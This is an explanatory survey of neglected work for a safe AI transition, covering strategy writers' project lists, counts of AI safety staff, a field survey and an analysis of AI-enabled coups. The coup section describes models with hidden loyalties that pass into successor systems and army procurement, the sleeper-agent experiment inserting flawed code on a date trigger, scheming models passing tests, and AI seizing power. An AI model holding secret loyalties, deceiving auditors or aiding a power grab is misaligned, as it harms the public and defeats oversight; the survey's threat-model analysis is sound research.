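# Work a safe AI transition needs that few people are doing: coup prevention, governance after AGI, tools for collective epistemics and emergency preparedness

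## Which gaps have been named since 2024, and by whom

Alignment, the best-known part of AI safety, is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Since 2024, several writers on AI strategy have argued that solving it would not be enough. They have published lists of other work that a safe transition to very capable AI seems to need, such as preventing coups carried out with AI, governing societies in which AI does most of the work, and building tools that help people find out what is true. According to most of the lists, hardly anyone does this work.

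### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most paid work at least as well as people can, though definitions vary. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) require performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, requires only that AI can match the economic output of a large share of humans, say half.

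Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, place it further along a continuum than human-level AGI, with a theoretical limit they call Universal AI at the far end. They also observe that human-level AGI, once far-fetched speculation, is now a target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

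An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. The systems find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems, which find still better algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop. They say it sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort yields at least a doubling of software performance, many times over. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages an improvement of only 1.5 times, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. Most inventions don't meet this condition. For example, the first successful office photocopier presumably sped up Xerox's work on photocopiers, but it didn't lead to an explosion in photocopier technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of accelerating progress in AI research at roughly even.

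A gap is work that strategy writers say a safe transition needs and that few people do. An owner is a person or body that has accepted responsibility for the work and would be blamed if it went undone. Work is staffed when it is somebody's main job and that person has enough money and authority to do it. For example, every tenant in a block of flats wants the smoke alarm on the shared stairs to work, but when the battery dies, each assumes a neighbour will change it. If the lease makes this the landlord's duty, the alarm has an owner, but the battery may still stay flat for months. The job is staffed once the landlord pays a caretaker who has the keys and a small budget.

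### The lists in order of date

The earliest list came out on 3 January 2024. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, wrote the series that now appears online as Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024); Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence. The full title continues "Other Than by Working on Alignment". Finnveden sorted the projects into four groups:

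- governance during explosive technological growth
- epistemics, meaning how people reach correct and well-considered beliefs
- the sentience and rights of digital minds
- backup plans in case alignment fails, together with work on making AI systems better at cooperation

He wrote that most of these projects would still be valuable even if AI were certain to be aligned, and that they would matter most if transformative AI arrived within about ten years. He argued only briefly for the importance of each topic.

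The governance article, Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), gives the reasoning behind the first group: governance barely keeps pace with technology now, and growth 30 times faster would bring a century's worth of inventions within a few years. The article included the heading "AI-assisted human coups" more than two years before the latest of the lists. It also notes that a persuasive case for explosive growth, such as its own, might encourage people to race towards it. Finnveden recognised this risk but on balance preferred that the world see what was coming.

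In early 2025, after leaving OpenAI and while deciding what to do next, Miles Brundage published *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)*. It lists five topics he considered very important, though he thought his own skills were better suited to other problems.

Brundage's first topic is helping people grasp how fast AI is moving, which he suspects may be the biggest bottleneck on every other problem. The second is the technical infrastructure, social norms and legal clarity needed for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), which he compares to stop lights and railroad tracks. Third, he expects AI to eliminate many millions of jobs within a few years, and wants forecasts of where the losses will fall and a picture of what life without paid employment should look like. The fourth topic is a compromise on the EU's AI Act that neither guts the law nor drives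 companies out of the European market. The fifth is AI literacy, since even very educated people fall for false outputs.

In March 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published the longest argument for any of the lists. They reject the view that the future depends on alignment alone, and set out a range of "grand challenges". Their scale is the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation whose members are all perfectly moral and work together for the best outcome. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about how to handle it shift the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of that difference. This threshold is lower than the usual one for existential risk, so a technology that let a totalitarian regime hold 1% of all resources for ever would qualify.

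Their challenges are:

- AI takeover
- highly destructive technologies
- mechanisms that concentrate power
- mechanisms that lock in values
- AI agents and digital minds
- space governance
- new competitive pressures
- epistemic disruption
- capturing the abundance that AI could bring
- unknown unknowns

Speed ties these together. The paper models technological progress with an equation from growth economics, in which the growth rate of technology equals αS^λA^(−β), where S is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, reflects that extra researchers become less useful as their number grows, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β, set at 2.4, reflects that ideas become harder to find as technology advances. With these values, a century of progress in ten years requires research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade. The conservative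 scenario covers the ten years after AI matches human researchers, and assumes that training runs can grow no further and that no software feedback loop occurs. Research effort still rises about ten-million-fold, which in the model produces more than three hundred years of progress at recent rates.

In the model, thinking can fully substitute for the rest of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that experiments, equipment and drug trials would slow progress, but still expect a century of progress in a decade. Human institutions would not speed up to match. If the Cuban missile crisis were compressed tenfold, it would last 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the broad range of challenges "looks alarmingly neglected", which is a judgement rather than a count. They also argue that some chances to act will close early, contrary to those who would leave everything but alignment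 to later AI systems.

MacAskill shortened the list in an undated post, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, which names six areas beyond AI takeover and engineered pandemics. They are preventing autocracy after AGI, governing the projects that build superintelligence, governing deep space, deciding what character AI should have, developing a system of AI rights, and building AI that improves reasoning and coordination. His reasons for choosing them are mostly structural. For instance, once human labour loses its value, a single person could in principle command both an army and an economy. He described the ideas as closer to proof of concept than to finished proposals.

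By March 2026 the problems had turned into job descriptions. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* describes eight projects, roughly in order of enthusiasm:

1. evaluating the character of AI models
2. automating macrostrategy, which is research into the largest strategic questions
3. testing models for sabotage and backdoors
4. brokering deals with AI systems that may be misaligned
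5. tools for collective epistemics
6. tools for coordination
7. a space governance institute
8. a coalition of machine-learning researchers who would act together if developers crossed agreed red lines

Five of the eight entries are explicit requests for a new organisation, institute or coalition, so the list is partly a call for people to take charge of the projects. Forethought was already working on two of them, character evaluation and space governance, though it said it was much less confident that space matters yet.

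The table compares the five lists. "Yes" means a list includes the work as something people should do, with or without its own heading.

| Gap | Finnveden, January 2024 | Brundage, early 2025 | MacAskill and Moorhouse, March 2025 | MacAskill, undated | Forethought, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI-enabled coups and power concentration | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| AI tools for collective epistemics and coordination | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
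| AI character | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Rights of digital minds | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| Rules for the intelligence explosion and the projects behind it | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| Space governance | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Awareness of how fast AI is moving | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Infrastructure for AI agents | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| Collective action by AI researchers | – | – | yes | – | yes |
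| Deals with misaligned AI | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Job losses; the EU AI Act; public AI literacy | – | yes | – | – | – |

None of the five lists has a main heading for planning for AI emergencies, which are fast-moving events that need decisions within hours or days and exceed what a developer can handle alone. How often a topic appears on these lists is therefore a poor test of whether a gap exists.

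### Who wrote them

Four of the five columns agree closely, and the people behind those four know one another well. MacAskill wrote or co-wrote two of the lists and helps lead the organisation that published a third and now hosts Finnveden's. In the acknowledgements to his series, Finnveden thanked Moorhouse and said that few of the ideas were original to him. He also credited discussions with MacAskill for part of his governance article. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote about concentrated power a year later, they cited a paper on AI-assisted seizures of power by Finnveden, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. Davidson had worked with Finnveden at Open Philanthropy and now helps lead Forethought.

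The overlap extends to the people who recommend the work to funders. Finnveden had also thanked Joe Carlsmith, a former senior adviser at Open Philanthropy who is now at Anthropic. Carlsmith calls Forethought's niche "highly neglected and crucially important" in an endorsement on a fundraising page for the group.

The four lists grew out of one long conversation, so they should count as closer to one source than to four. That doesn't make them wrong. People who talk often may come to agree because the arguments are good, and this circle does revise its views. The 2026 list has no separate project on the rights of digital minds, and according to a note at its end, others at Forethought disagree somewhat about which items belong on it.

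Brundage's list comes closest to an independent check, but it overlaps with the others in only two rows of the table. This limited overlap is hard to interpret because he was listing topics he would not work on. He may have left out coups and epistemics because he thought them unimportant, because he planned to work on them himself, or because five topics were enough for one post.

### Lists from further away

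Dickens's review assumes the principles of effective altruism, the movement MacAskill helped to found, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, but it identifies different gaps. He recommends talking to policy-makers about extinction risk from AI, drafting legislation, pressing developers to train models that take animals' interests into account, and planning for animal welfare after transformative AI. He complains that the field produces far more research than advocacy. He disagrees with Forethought about AI-enabled coups and digital sentience. He accepts that they matter, but sees "no visible path" to solving them before transformative AI arrives. That judgment deserves attention but not too much weight, since he had three months for the whole review and says that he discussed these topics only briefly.

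The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 countries asked the G7 High-Level Panel of Experts on AI to explore what AI means for the economy and the financial sector. The panel's report works through AI scenarios and their economic effects, then makes immediate recommendations for what it calls AI policy preparedness. This is close to Brundage's third topic and far from coups or digital minds. Unlike the other authors, the panel was working for officials with the power to act. Job losses and financial instability fall within the remit of existing ministries and central banks, but it is much less obvious which office should look after the rights of digital minds.

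The sharpest dissent comes from *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates the social effects of automated systems. The paper rejects talk of AGI and superintelligence as technological determinism, the assumption that technology always advances inevitably. It also argues that the AGI, effective-altruist and longtermist perspectives (longtermists give great moral weight to the far future) receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and politics.

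Forethought calls the work neglected, while AlgorithmWatch regards the school of thought behind it as overfunded compared with work on the harms AI does now. Both could be right, because Forethought's claim is about particular tasks, and a well-funded school of thought can still have almost nobody doing a task it considers essential. Whether that is true here depends on how many people work on each task.

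## How few people work on these gaps, and what the numbers show

Most headcounts cover AI safety as a whole and include little on these gaps. The most directly relevant figures come from *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. It estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if alignment has failed), compared with tens on each of many other risks. 80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people working on AI-driven concentration of power. These figures are round, and they come from an organisation that MacAskill co-founded.

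### Counting the field

Stephen McAleese has published the most detailed counts of people working on AI safety. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) put the field at about 400 full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount of work done by several people part-time. About 300 were in technical research on AI systems, and about 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's 2025 update estimated roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTE, or 1,100 in all.

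For the update, McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results. He then looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and research output, and estimated its FTE by intuition. One version of the list has 70 technical organisations, including a few that have closed, with 645 FTE, and 45 non-technical organisations with 489. A reader noticed that this version listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40.

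The entry for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence shows how widely estimates made with this method can vary. In 2022 the centre had 21 research fellows, many of whom also worked elsewhere, and McAleese conservatively counted 5 as working on AI safety. The 2025 list gives 25. One of the centre's researchers replied that perhaps a quarter of that work is relevant to governing very capable AI, which would make the figure about 6.

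Several commenters still thought the total too low. One, who does technical safety research at a university, argued that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which misses many academics, Chinese research institutes and American programmes on "responsible AI". McAleese agreed that the count depended on how organisations label themselves.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept rising. In 2022 he estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but the new data implied more than 100. The commenter reasoned that if each update adds people who had been there for years, the current count probably misses people too, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a simpler model, which assumes each organisation has been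 its current size since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers as far back as 2010. His reply weakens the commenter's inference but doesn't address the complaint about labels.

Non-technical staff rose fivefold between the two estimates, but the trend McAleese fitted to the newer data is about 30% a year, which compounds to only 2.2 times over three years. Some of the difference probably comes from a longer list of organisations, but some is real growth, since the European AI Office, which he entered at 50 FTE, opened only in 2024.

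80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites the total of 1,100 and says it may be an undercount, for the same reason as the university researcher. It estimates that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks of all kinds. If around 1,000 of them work on alignment and control, a thousand or more must work on something else, presumably mostly policy and the misuse of AI. The shortage is therefore in particular tasks rather than in all work outside alignment, and a large total for "other AI risks" could hide several tasks that almost nobody works on. Even a few thousand people is small compared with other causes. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

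We can't tell from McAleese's list how many people work on each gap. He sorted technical organisations by research area, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and the rest by broad type, such as governance or advocacy. Neither scheme has a category for coups, collective epistemics or emergencies. Forethought, with 8 FTE, and Formation Research, with 2, are among the entries closest to the gaps. Formation Research studies how a bad state of affairs could become locked in. People elsewhere on the list may spend part of their time on a gap, but the spreadsheet doesn't record that.

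A count from March 2026 covers only the companies. In *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column in Mint, Parmy Olson reports that four AI developers declined to give staff numbers. She then asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or roughly 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low but offered no alternative figures. Anthropic added that safety is part of all its key teams' work.

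Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, whereas McAleese had put the number at 40 about six months earlier. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but the two also used different definitions. McAleese tried to count teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. Glass.ai also counted security staff, fellows on temporary contracts and people who had taken part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Since counts based on two reasonable definitions differ by a factor of three for one company, an estimate that "30 people" work on a gap should be treated as at least that uncertain.

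### Where people in the field want more effort

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees where people ought to be working, which headcounts don't show. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit for people who lead work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

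Respondents rated whether the community working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each area "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-run future good as well as avoid catastrophe, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize power, averaged −0.14.

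The slightly negative average comes almost entirely from people who expect AGI later. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned takeover, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. A plausible reason is that people who expect AGI within a few years think there is time to address only the most immediate danger, while those who expect it in the late 2030s think there is also time to build institutions.

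The organisers also asked respondents to choose up to three of fourteen sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical safety research came tenth, with 15% choosing it. Some of the field's leaders evidently agree with Dickens that it produces too much research and too little advocacy.

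Some of the memos that attendees wrote for the summit proposed crisis action plans and exercises in which people rehearse life after AGI. Emergency planning therefore had advocates at the summit, even though it was not a main heading in any of the five lists. The organisers' summary of the memos reports broad agreement that the field is shorter of talent than of money.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the survey mostly amplified views that were already prominent. By his account, the organisers chose invitees partly because they shared a set of views, then gave them a reading list featuring memos by prominent members of the same circle. Several of those memos argued for more work on AI-enabled takeover. The organisers then polled the invitees and presented the results as what leaders of the field think. Kulveit guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking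 on existential risk and AI safety.

He also found the question ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined new money and voted for more of everything. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, where misaligned takeover was the obvious place to cut to fund increases elsewhere. In line with this, one respondent wrote that all the areas deserved much more support, so the answers mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected. A score of −0.14 therefore doesn't mean that respondents think misaligned AI is a minor risk.

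An organiser conceded the point about selection and agreed that some attendees had answered the survey after seeing the agenda and memos. The organiser replied that the team had picked memos for the reading list only at the start, then ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos on the risks from aligned AI, including takeover by the people who control it, did very well in the voting, while some of the organisers' own picks did less well. The organiser also thought many people had probably filled in the survey before reading anything, but didn't have full data.

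The votes are decent evidence that the organisers did not impose the topic. But the objection about who attended still stands, because the voters were the same invited people. Another critic named five groups that the event might underrepresent, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of them were decently represented. The survey is best read as a record of what one influential part of the field wants. It adds little independent support to the lists, since it draws on much the same circle, but it suggests where that circle's money and people may go next.

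### What one more person adds

Small numbers matter to these writers because of an argument about diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours looks for problems that are big, solvable and neglected. A common way of making this precise is to assume that progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it. If n people work on a problem, their total contribution is then

importance × tractability × ln(n).

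Importance is the value of solving the whole problem. Tractability measures how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort solves. With a logarithm, every doubling of the workforce achieves the same amount, so that going from 30 people to 60 does as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The slope of ln(n) is 1/n, which means that one more person adds approximately

importance × tractability ÷ n.

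Suppose that 1,000 people work on alignment and 30 on coup prevention. If the two problems are equally important and equally tractable, the next person achieves about 33 times as much (1,000 ÷ 30) by working on coup prevention. Now suppose, fairly pessimistically, that coup prevention is only a tenth as important and a third as tractable. The advantage shrinks to 33 × 1/10 × 1/3, or about 1.1, which makes the two options almost equal. The table repeats the calculation with other headcounts.

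| People on alignment | People on coups | Advantage of coups, all else equal | Advantage at a tenth of the importance and a third of the tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 33 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 67 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 17 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 5.6 | 0.19 |

The second row assumes that the count for alignment misses half the people, as the commenter on McAleese's figures thought possible. In the third row, the smaller field has doubled. This could easily happen while a newcomer is still learning the subject, particularly if the leaders who wanted more work on takeover act on their answers. What matters to somebody choosing a career is how many colleagues they will have once their work is useful. If that number is 60, then on the pessimistic assumptions the newcomer would do better to join the larger field of 1,000.

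The fourth row concerns people who do relevant work that isn't labelled AI safety. Constitutional lawyers, election officials, military lawyers and scholars of democracy have long worked against illegitimate seizures of power, and few of them would turn up in a search for AI safety organisations. If, purely for illustration, there were 3,000 such people and 5% of their work also helped to prevent a coup carried out with AI, they would add 150 full-time equivalents. The field would grow from 30 to 180, and an advantage of 33 would fall to less than 6.

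The difference between labelled and total effort can be very large, as it is for climate change. According to 80,000 Hours, philanthropists spend $6–10 billion a year on it, which is less than 1% of the roughly $1.6 trillion in climate finance of all kinds. For pandemics the difference is much smaller, with about $1 billion of philanthropy and probably less than $10 billion in all aimed at the worst cases. Because the ratio of specialists to everyone else varies so much between problems, we can't judge how neglected a problem is from a low count of specialists alone. The case for calling a gap neglected is strongest when the existing professions lack a necessary skill. For example, a constitutional lawyer may know how an elected leader can abuse emergency powers but not how to test an AI model for hidden instructions.

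The formula also fails when numbers are very small. It makes the first person on any problem infinitely valuable, since ln(n) falls without limit as n approaches zero, but in practice the first person may achieve very little. For example, a desk that must answer the telephone at every hour of the week in case of an AI emergency needs at least five people working 40 hours each, because four would leave 8 of the week's 168 hours uncovered. The fifth hire can be worth more than the first, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. For work like this, the useful comparison is between a whole new team and the same number of people added to an established field. Somebody also has to found and fund the team before individual recruits can do much good, which may be why most of Forethought's 2026 projects are requests for new organisations.

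A gap may also be empty because the work isn't worth doing. The formula treats the number of people working on a problem and its tractability as separate, but they are often connected. If able people have looked at a problem, found nothing useful to do and left, the low headcount is evidence of low tractability. Someone who multiplies by 33 for neglectedness without lowering their estimate of tractability will overrate problems that others had good reason to avoid. Dickens raises this concern about AI-enabled coups and digital sentience, seeing no path to solving either in time. Forethought raises a milder one about space governance, which it is not sure matters yet.

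Problems can also be neglected for reasons unrelated to their merit. 80,000 Hours points out that future generations can neither vote nor buy anything, so politicians and companies have little reason to serve them. Much of the benefit of preventing a permanent dictatorship would go to people not yet born. Some problems are also new. Few people had considered AI-assisted coups before Finnveden published his heading on them in January 2024, so people have had little time to take up the problem or reject it. Its neglect is therefore weaker evidence against working on it than a long record of abandoned attempts would be.

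## How advanced AI could let a small group seize power

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by one person or a small group, made possible by advanced AI. The fullest case that this could happen, even in an established democracy, is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It starts from the premise that no dictator can collect the taxes, run the ministries and carry the guns alone. Any of the people who do these jobs can refuse an order, stall or talk to a journalist. If AI could do the jobs as well as people can, a leader would no longer need those people's cooperation.

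### Why coups have needed so many people

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. They are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, Davidson explained why that expectation matters. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a contest over what soldiers expect of one another. Hardly any soldier wants to fight other soldiers from the same country, so the safe choice for each is to join the side that everyone expects to win, even if they dislike it. A minority can therefore take over an army when most soldiers oppose it but don't know that they are the majority.

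Automation could make it easier to assemble the minority of a military needed for a coup, because no human soldier would have to join. Davidson suggested that 10% of an automated force would be enough if it secretly obeyed a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

A new regime also needs people's cooperation after it takes power. Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction had spread through so much of society. The regime couldn't run the country without the people it had alienated. With enough AI workers, it might have been able to, and strikes would have lost most of their effect.

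In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini also worries that people in power will get cheap "AI employees" that never push back against unethical requests. Whether AI employees would push back depends on how developers train them, and much of Forethought's argument is about why that training might go wrong.

### Three risk factors

The simplest risk factor is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. A head of state or chief executive has ordinary reasons to want this, even with no plan to seize power, and often has the authority to insist on it. It could also happen through carelessness. Guns and tanks can't refuse orders, and the law holds the person who uses them responsible. If an army treats autonomous robots the same way, nobody is left to refuse an illegal order. Forethought imagines a case where robots, built hurriedly in a crisis,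 must obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the armed forces, but he isn't confident that its text would forbid a robot army loyal to the president.

An AI model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately built it to serve a particular actor and hidden this from its users and auditors. Such a model would work like a human spy, except that it could pass its loyalty on to other models. If AI systems do the research at an AI company, a model loyal to the chief executive could build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually into systems that the army buys, so checks at purchase might come years too late.

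Researchers have built crude versions of hidden behaviour. In Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiment, which Davidson described to 80,000 Hours in 2025, a model wrote secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 but inserted flaws when the year was 2024. Davidson thought that anyone able to try a million different inputs on such a model would probably notice something wrong, so he didn't regard undetected loyalties as a danger at that time. He expects them to become feasible before scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own, because a scheming model has to work out for itself how to pass every test, while a large team, human or AI, could work on disguising a secretly loyal one.

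The last risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. The number of leading developers may fall as costs rise, as the first company to automate AI research pulls ahead, or as a government merges the companies into one project. Access may also narrow within each company. A company might keep its most dangerous capabilities from the public and most of its staff, while its executives insist on unrestricted use. Once AI does the research, the company may no longer employ researchers who need access.

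Davidson supposes that the computers used to develop a superhuman system could then run hundreds of millions of copies of it. An executive with such access who diverted 1% of the copies would have the equivalent of at least a million talented people working on a plan to take power. Forethought estimates 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030, but it assumes that AI needs no more computation than a human brain for the same work.

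Each factor makes the others more likely. A company leader with an openly obedient AI workforce could order it to build secret loyalties into the next model. A head of state with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal AI systems into the army. And a secretly loyal model could do its best work for one person and hold back for everyone else. That person would then in effect have exclusive access to the model's full abilities, even if anyone could buy it.

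### Three routes to power

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson distinguished three routes, which plotters could also combine. The table sets out what each would require.

| Route | Who might attempt it | Main risk factors | What must already be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military coup | Head of state, senior officer or AI company leader | Open loyalty, secret loyalty, or exclusive access to hacking ability | The army relies on many fully autonomous systems |
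| Privately built force | AI company leader, or an official who abuses procurement | Exclusive access | AI can design and manufacture weapons with few or no people |
| Elected leader dismantling checks | Head of state | Open loyalty and exclusive access | AI does much of the government's work, or advises the leader far better than it advises opponents |

In a military coup, the plotter takes control of existing armed forces. The whole army need not be automated, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces did not intervene.

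There is much less precedent for a privately built force. American fruit companies helped to bring about coups in poor countries, but Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over a state. One reason he gave is that weapons have needed soldiers, whom the army trains and who are committed to the rule of law. Another is that armies buy from several companies, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one company's AI designed most of the weapons, that company would not need to conspire with other suppliers. This route would still require more advanced technology than the others, since an entire arms industry would have to run almost without people and without anyone noticing.

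Among these routes, a takeover by an elected leader has the most recent precedents. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years before Hugo Chávez won office with a popular mandate for reform. By 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. A leader taking this route has to keep a coalition together and find justifications that supporters can accept. Officials can delay carrying out orders or resign in protest. Replacing them with AI systems would give the leader more freedom and make it easier to enforce laws selectively against opponents. This route probably depends least on AI, because the leader starts with legal authority and doesn't have to hide.

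### What the argument needs from AI, and the evidence of 2026

Forethought says that all three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. The two loyalty factors also require governments and armies to deploy such systems widely. Evidence of exclusive access is likely to appear first because it doesn't depend on that deployment.

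These abilities may not arrive together. Davidson told AXRP that studies of AI persuasion had surprised him, including one in which AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum did about as well as those of the most persuasive people. He was citing the results from memory, and the interviewer, Daniel Filan, understood that the study would not be published because it had broken the forum's rules. Davidson expected strategic planning to come later than coding or mathematics. A program can check at once whether code runs, but a political plan may take years to succeed or fail, and the reasons are hard to identify.

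Hacking provides the clearest test so far. In 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, too dangerous to release to the public. The company limited access to its own staff, a small set of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which use the model to strengthen their defences.

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Mythos makes some routes to a coup more plausible because a group would need fewer people to cause targeted disruption. The post describes Glasswing as a useful precedent because it let defenders prepare first. But Glasswing also left a private company to decide who may use a strategically important technology and who may prepare against it.

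The episode bears out Forethought's prediction that developers would keep their most powerful hacking systems from the public. It doesn't show the extreme concentration that the coup argument needs, because several large companies had access to Mythos and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested it, so knowledge of the capability extended beyond a handful of executives. The contributor also expected rival developers to catch up soon. If they do, many groups might be able to cause disruption, but none would have the lasting lead that Forethought fears. Causing disruption also falls far short of controlling a country. Forethought's hacking route works only if there are autonomous forces to capture, and Mythos has no bearing on how soon armies will deploy them.

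### Could the plotter lose control to the AI?

Filan suggested that the danger to the plotters themselves might deter them. A company that can give its model a secret loyalty knows that models can hide their goals, so it should worry that the model is hiding goals from the company too. The head of an AI company also already has a comfortable life, and might not want to risk it on a coup with a one in twenty chance of handing the world to an AI.

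Davidson wasn't convinced. The company would have taught the model to pass outsiders' tests, but it could keep better tests of its own that the model had never seen. And if the company had already accepted a 5% risk of misalignment when releasing the model, adding a loyalty would not necessarily raise that risk much. Filan answered that a coup plotter must also spread the model further and faster than planned, especially into the army. Davidson accepted this and agreed that it would give companies worried about misalignment a reason to hesitate.

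The deterrent therefore works best on people who take misalignment seriously, and does little to stop someone who wrongly believes the AI is safe. Forethought points out that such a person's coup might succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself.

### Would existing institutions stop it?

Davidson himself gives good reasons to doubt that a company could take over an army. Armed forces would use hundreds of AI systems in complicated combinations, and a general-purpose model would have to build a hidden loyalty into all the important ones. Contractors would review the designs. The armed forces take security seriously, and they might well look for this kind of tampering if they feared that foreign spies had got into AI companies. Even years later, someone with a better test could uncover the plot by examining a stored copy of the model.

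A head of state faces fewer of these obstacles, because a leader who claims that loyal AI is lawful and proper has no need to hide it. Courts, legislators and officers would have to object openly and do so before robots replace soldiers, after which their refusal would lose its force. Institutional resistance is therefore a much better defence against a coup by a company than against one by a head of state. In the 80,000 Hours guide *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar notes that almost everyone has an interest in resisting, including most people who are powerful now. They can resist only if they understand what is happening, and secrecy, very rapid progress and AI advisers that favour their makers could all prevent them from understanding it.

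Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up". He thought a small number of companies were likely to control the strongest AI, but he was less sure of two further steps. An executive would have to do something egregious before anyone put checks in place, and the plan would have to work technically. He gave each step about 40%. Multiplying them gives 16%, which is already above his 10%, and he said the route through a head of state might have to be added. If that route were equally likely and independent, the chance of at least one coup would be 1 − 0.84², or about 29%. With 20% for each step, the same calculation gives about 8%. Because the result changes so much with these guesses, the estimate is useful mainly for showing which steps he doubts.

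### Would a single dominant power be safer?

Some concentration of power might reduce other dangers. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a sole AI developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety. If only one actor had the most dangerous capabilities, terrorists would find it harder to use AI to make biological weapons. And if one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers.

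This objection depends on strong assumptions. Suppose that without a coup there is a 10% chance of a misaligned AI takeover (Davidson's rough figure), that such a takeover would destroy all the value of the future, and that a coup would remove this risk completely. The coup would then be better only if the resulting dictatorship destroyed less than 10% of the future's value. If the coup removed only half the risk, the limit would fall to about 5%. The limits would be much higher for someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 50%, so people who agree about how bad dictatorship is can still disagree about this objection.

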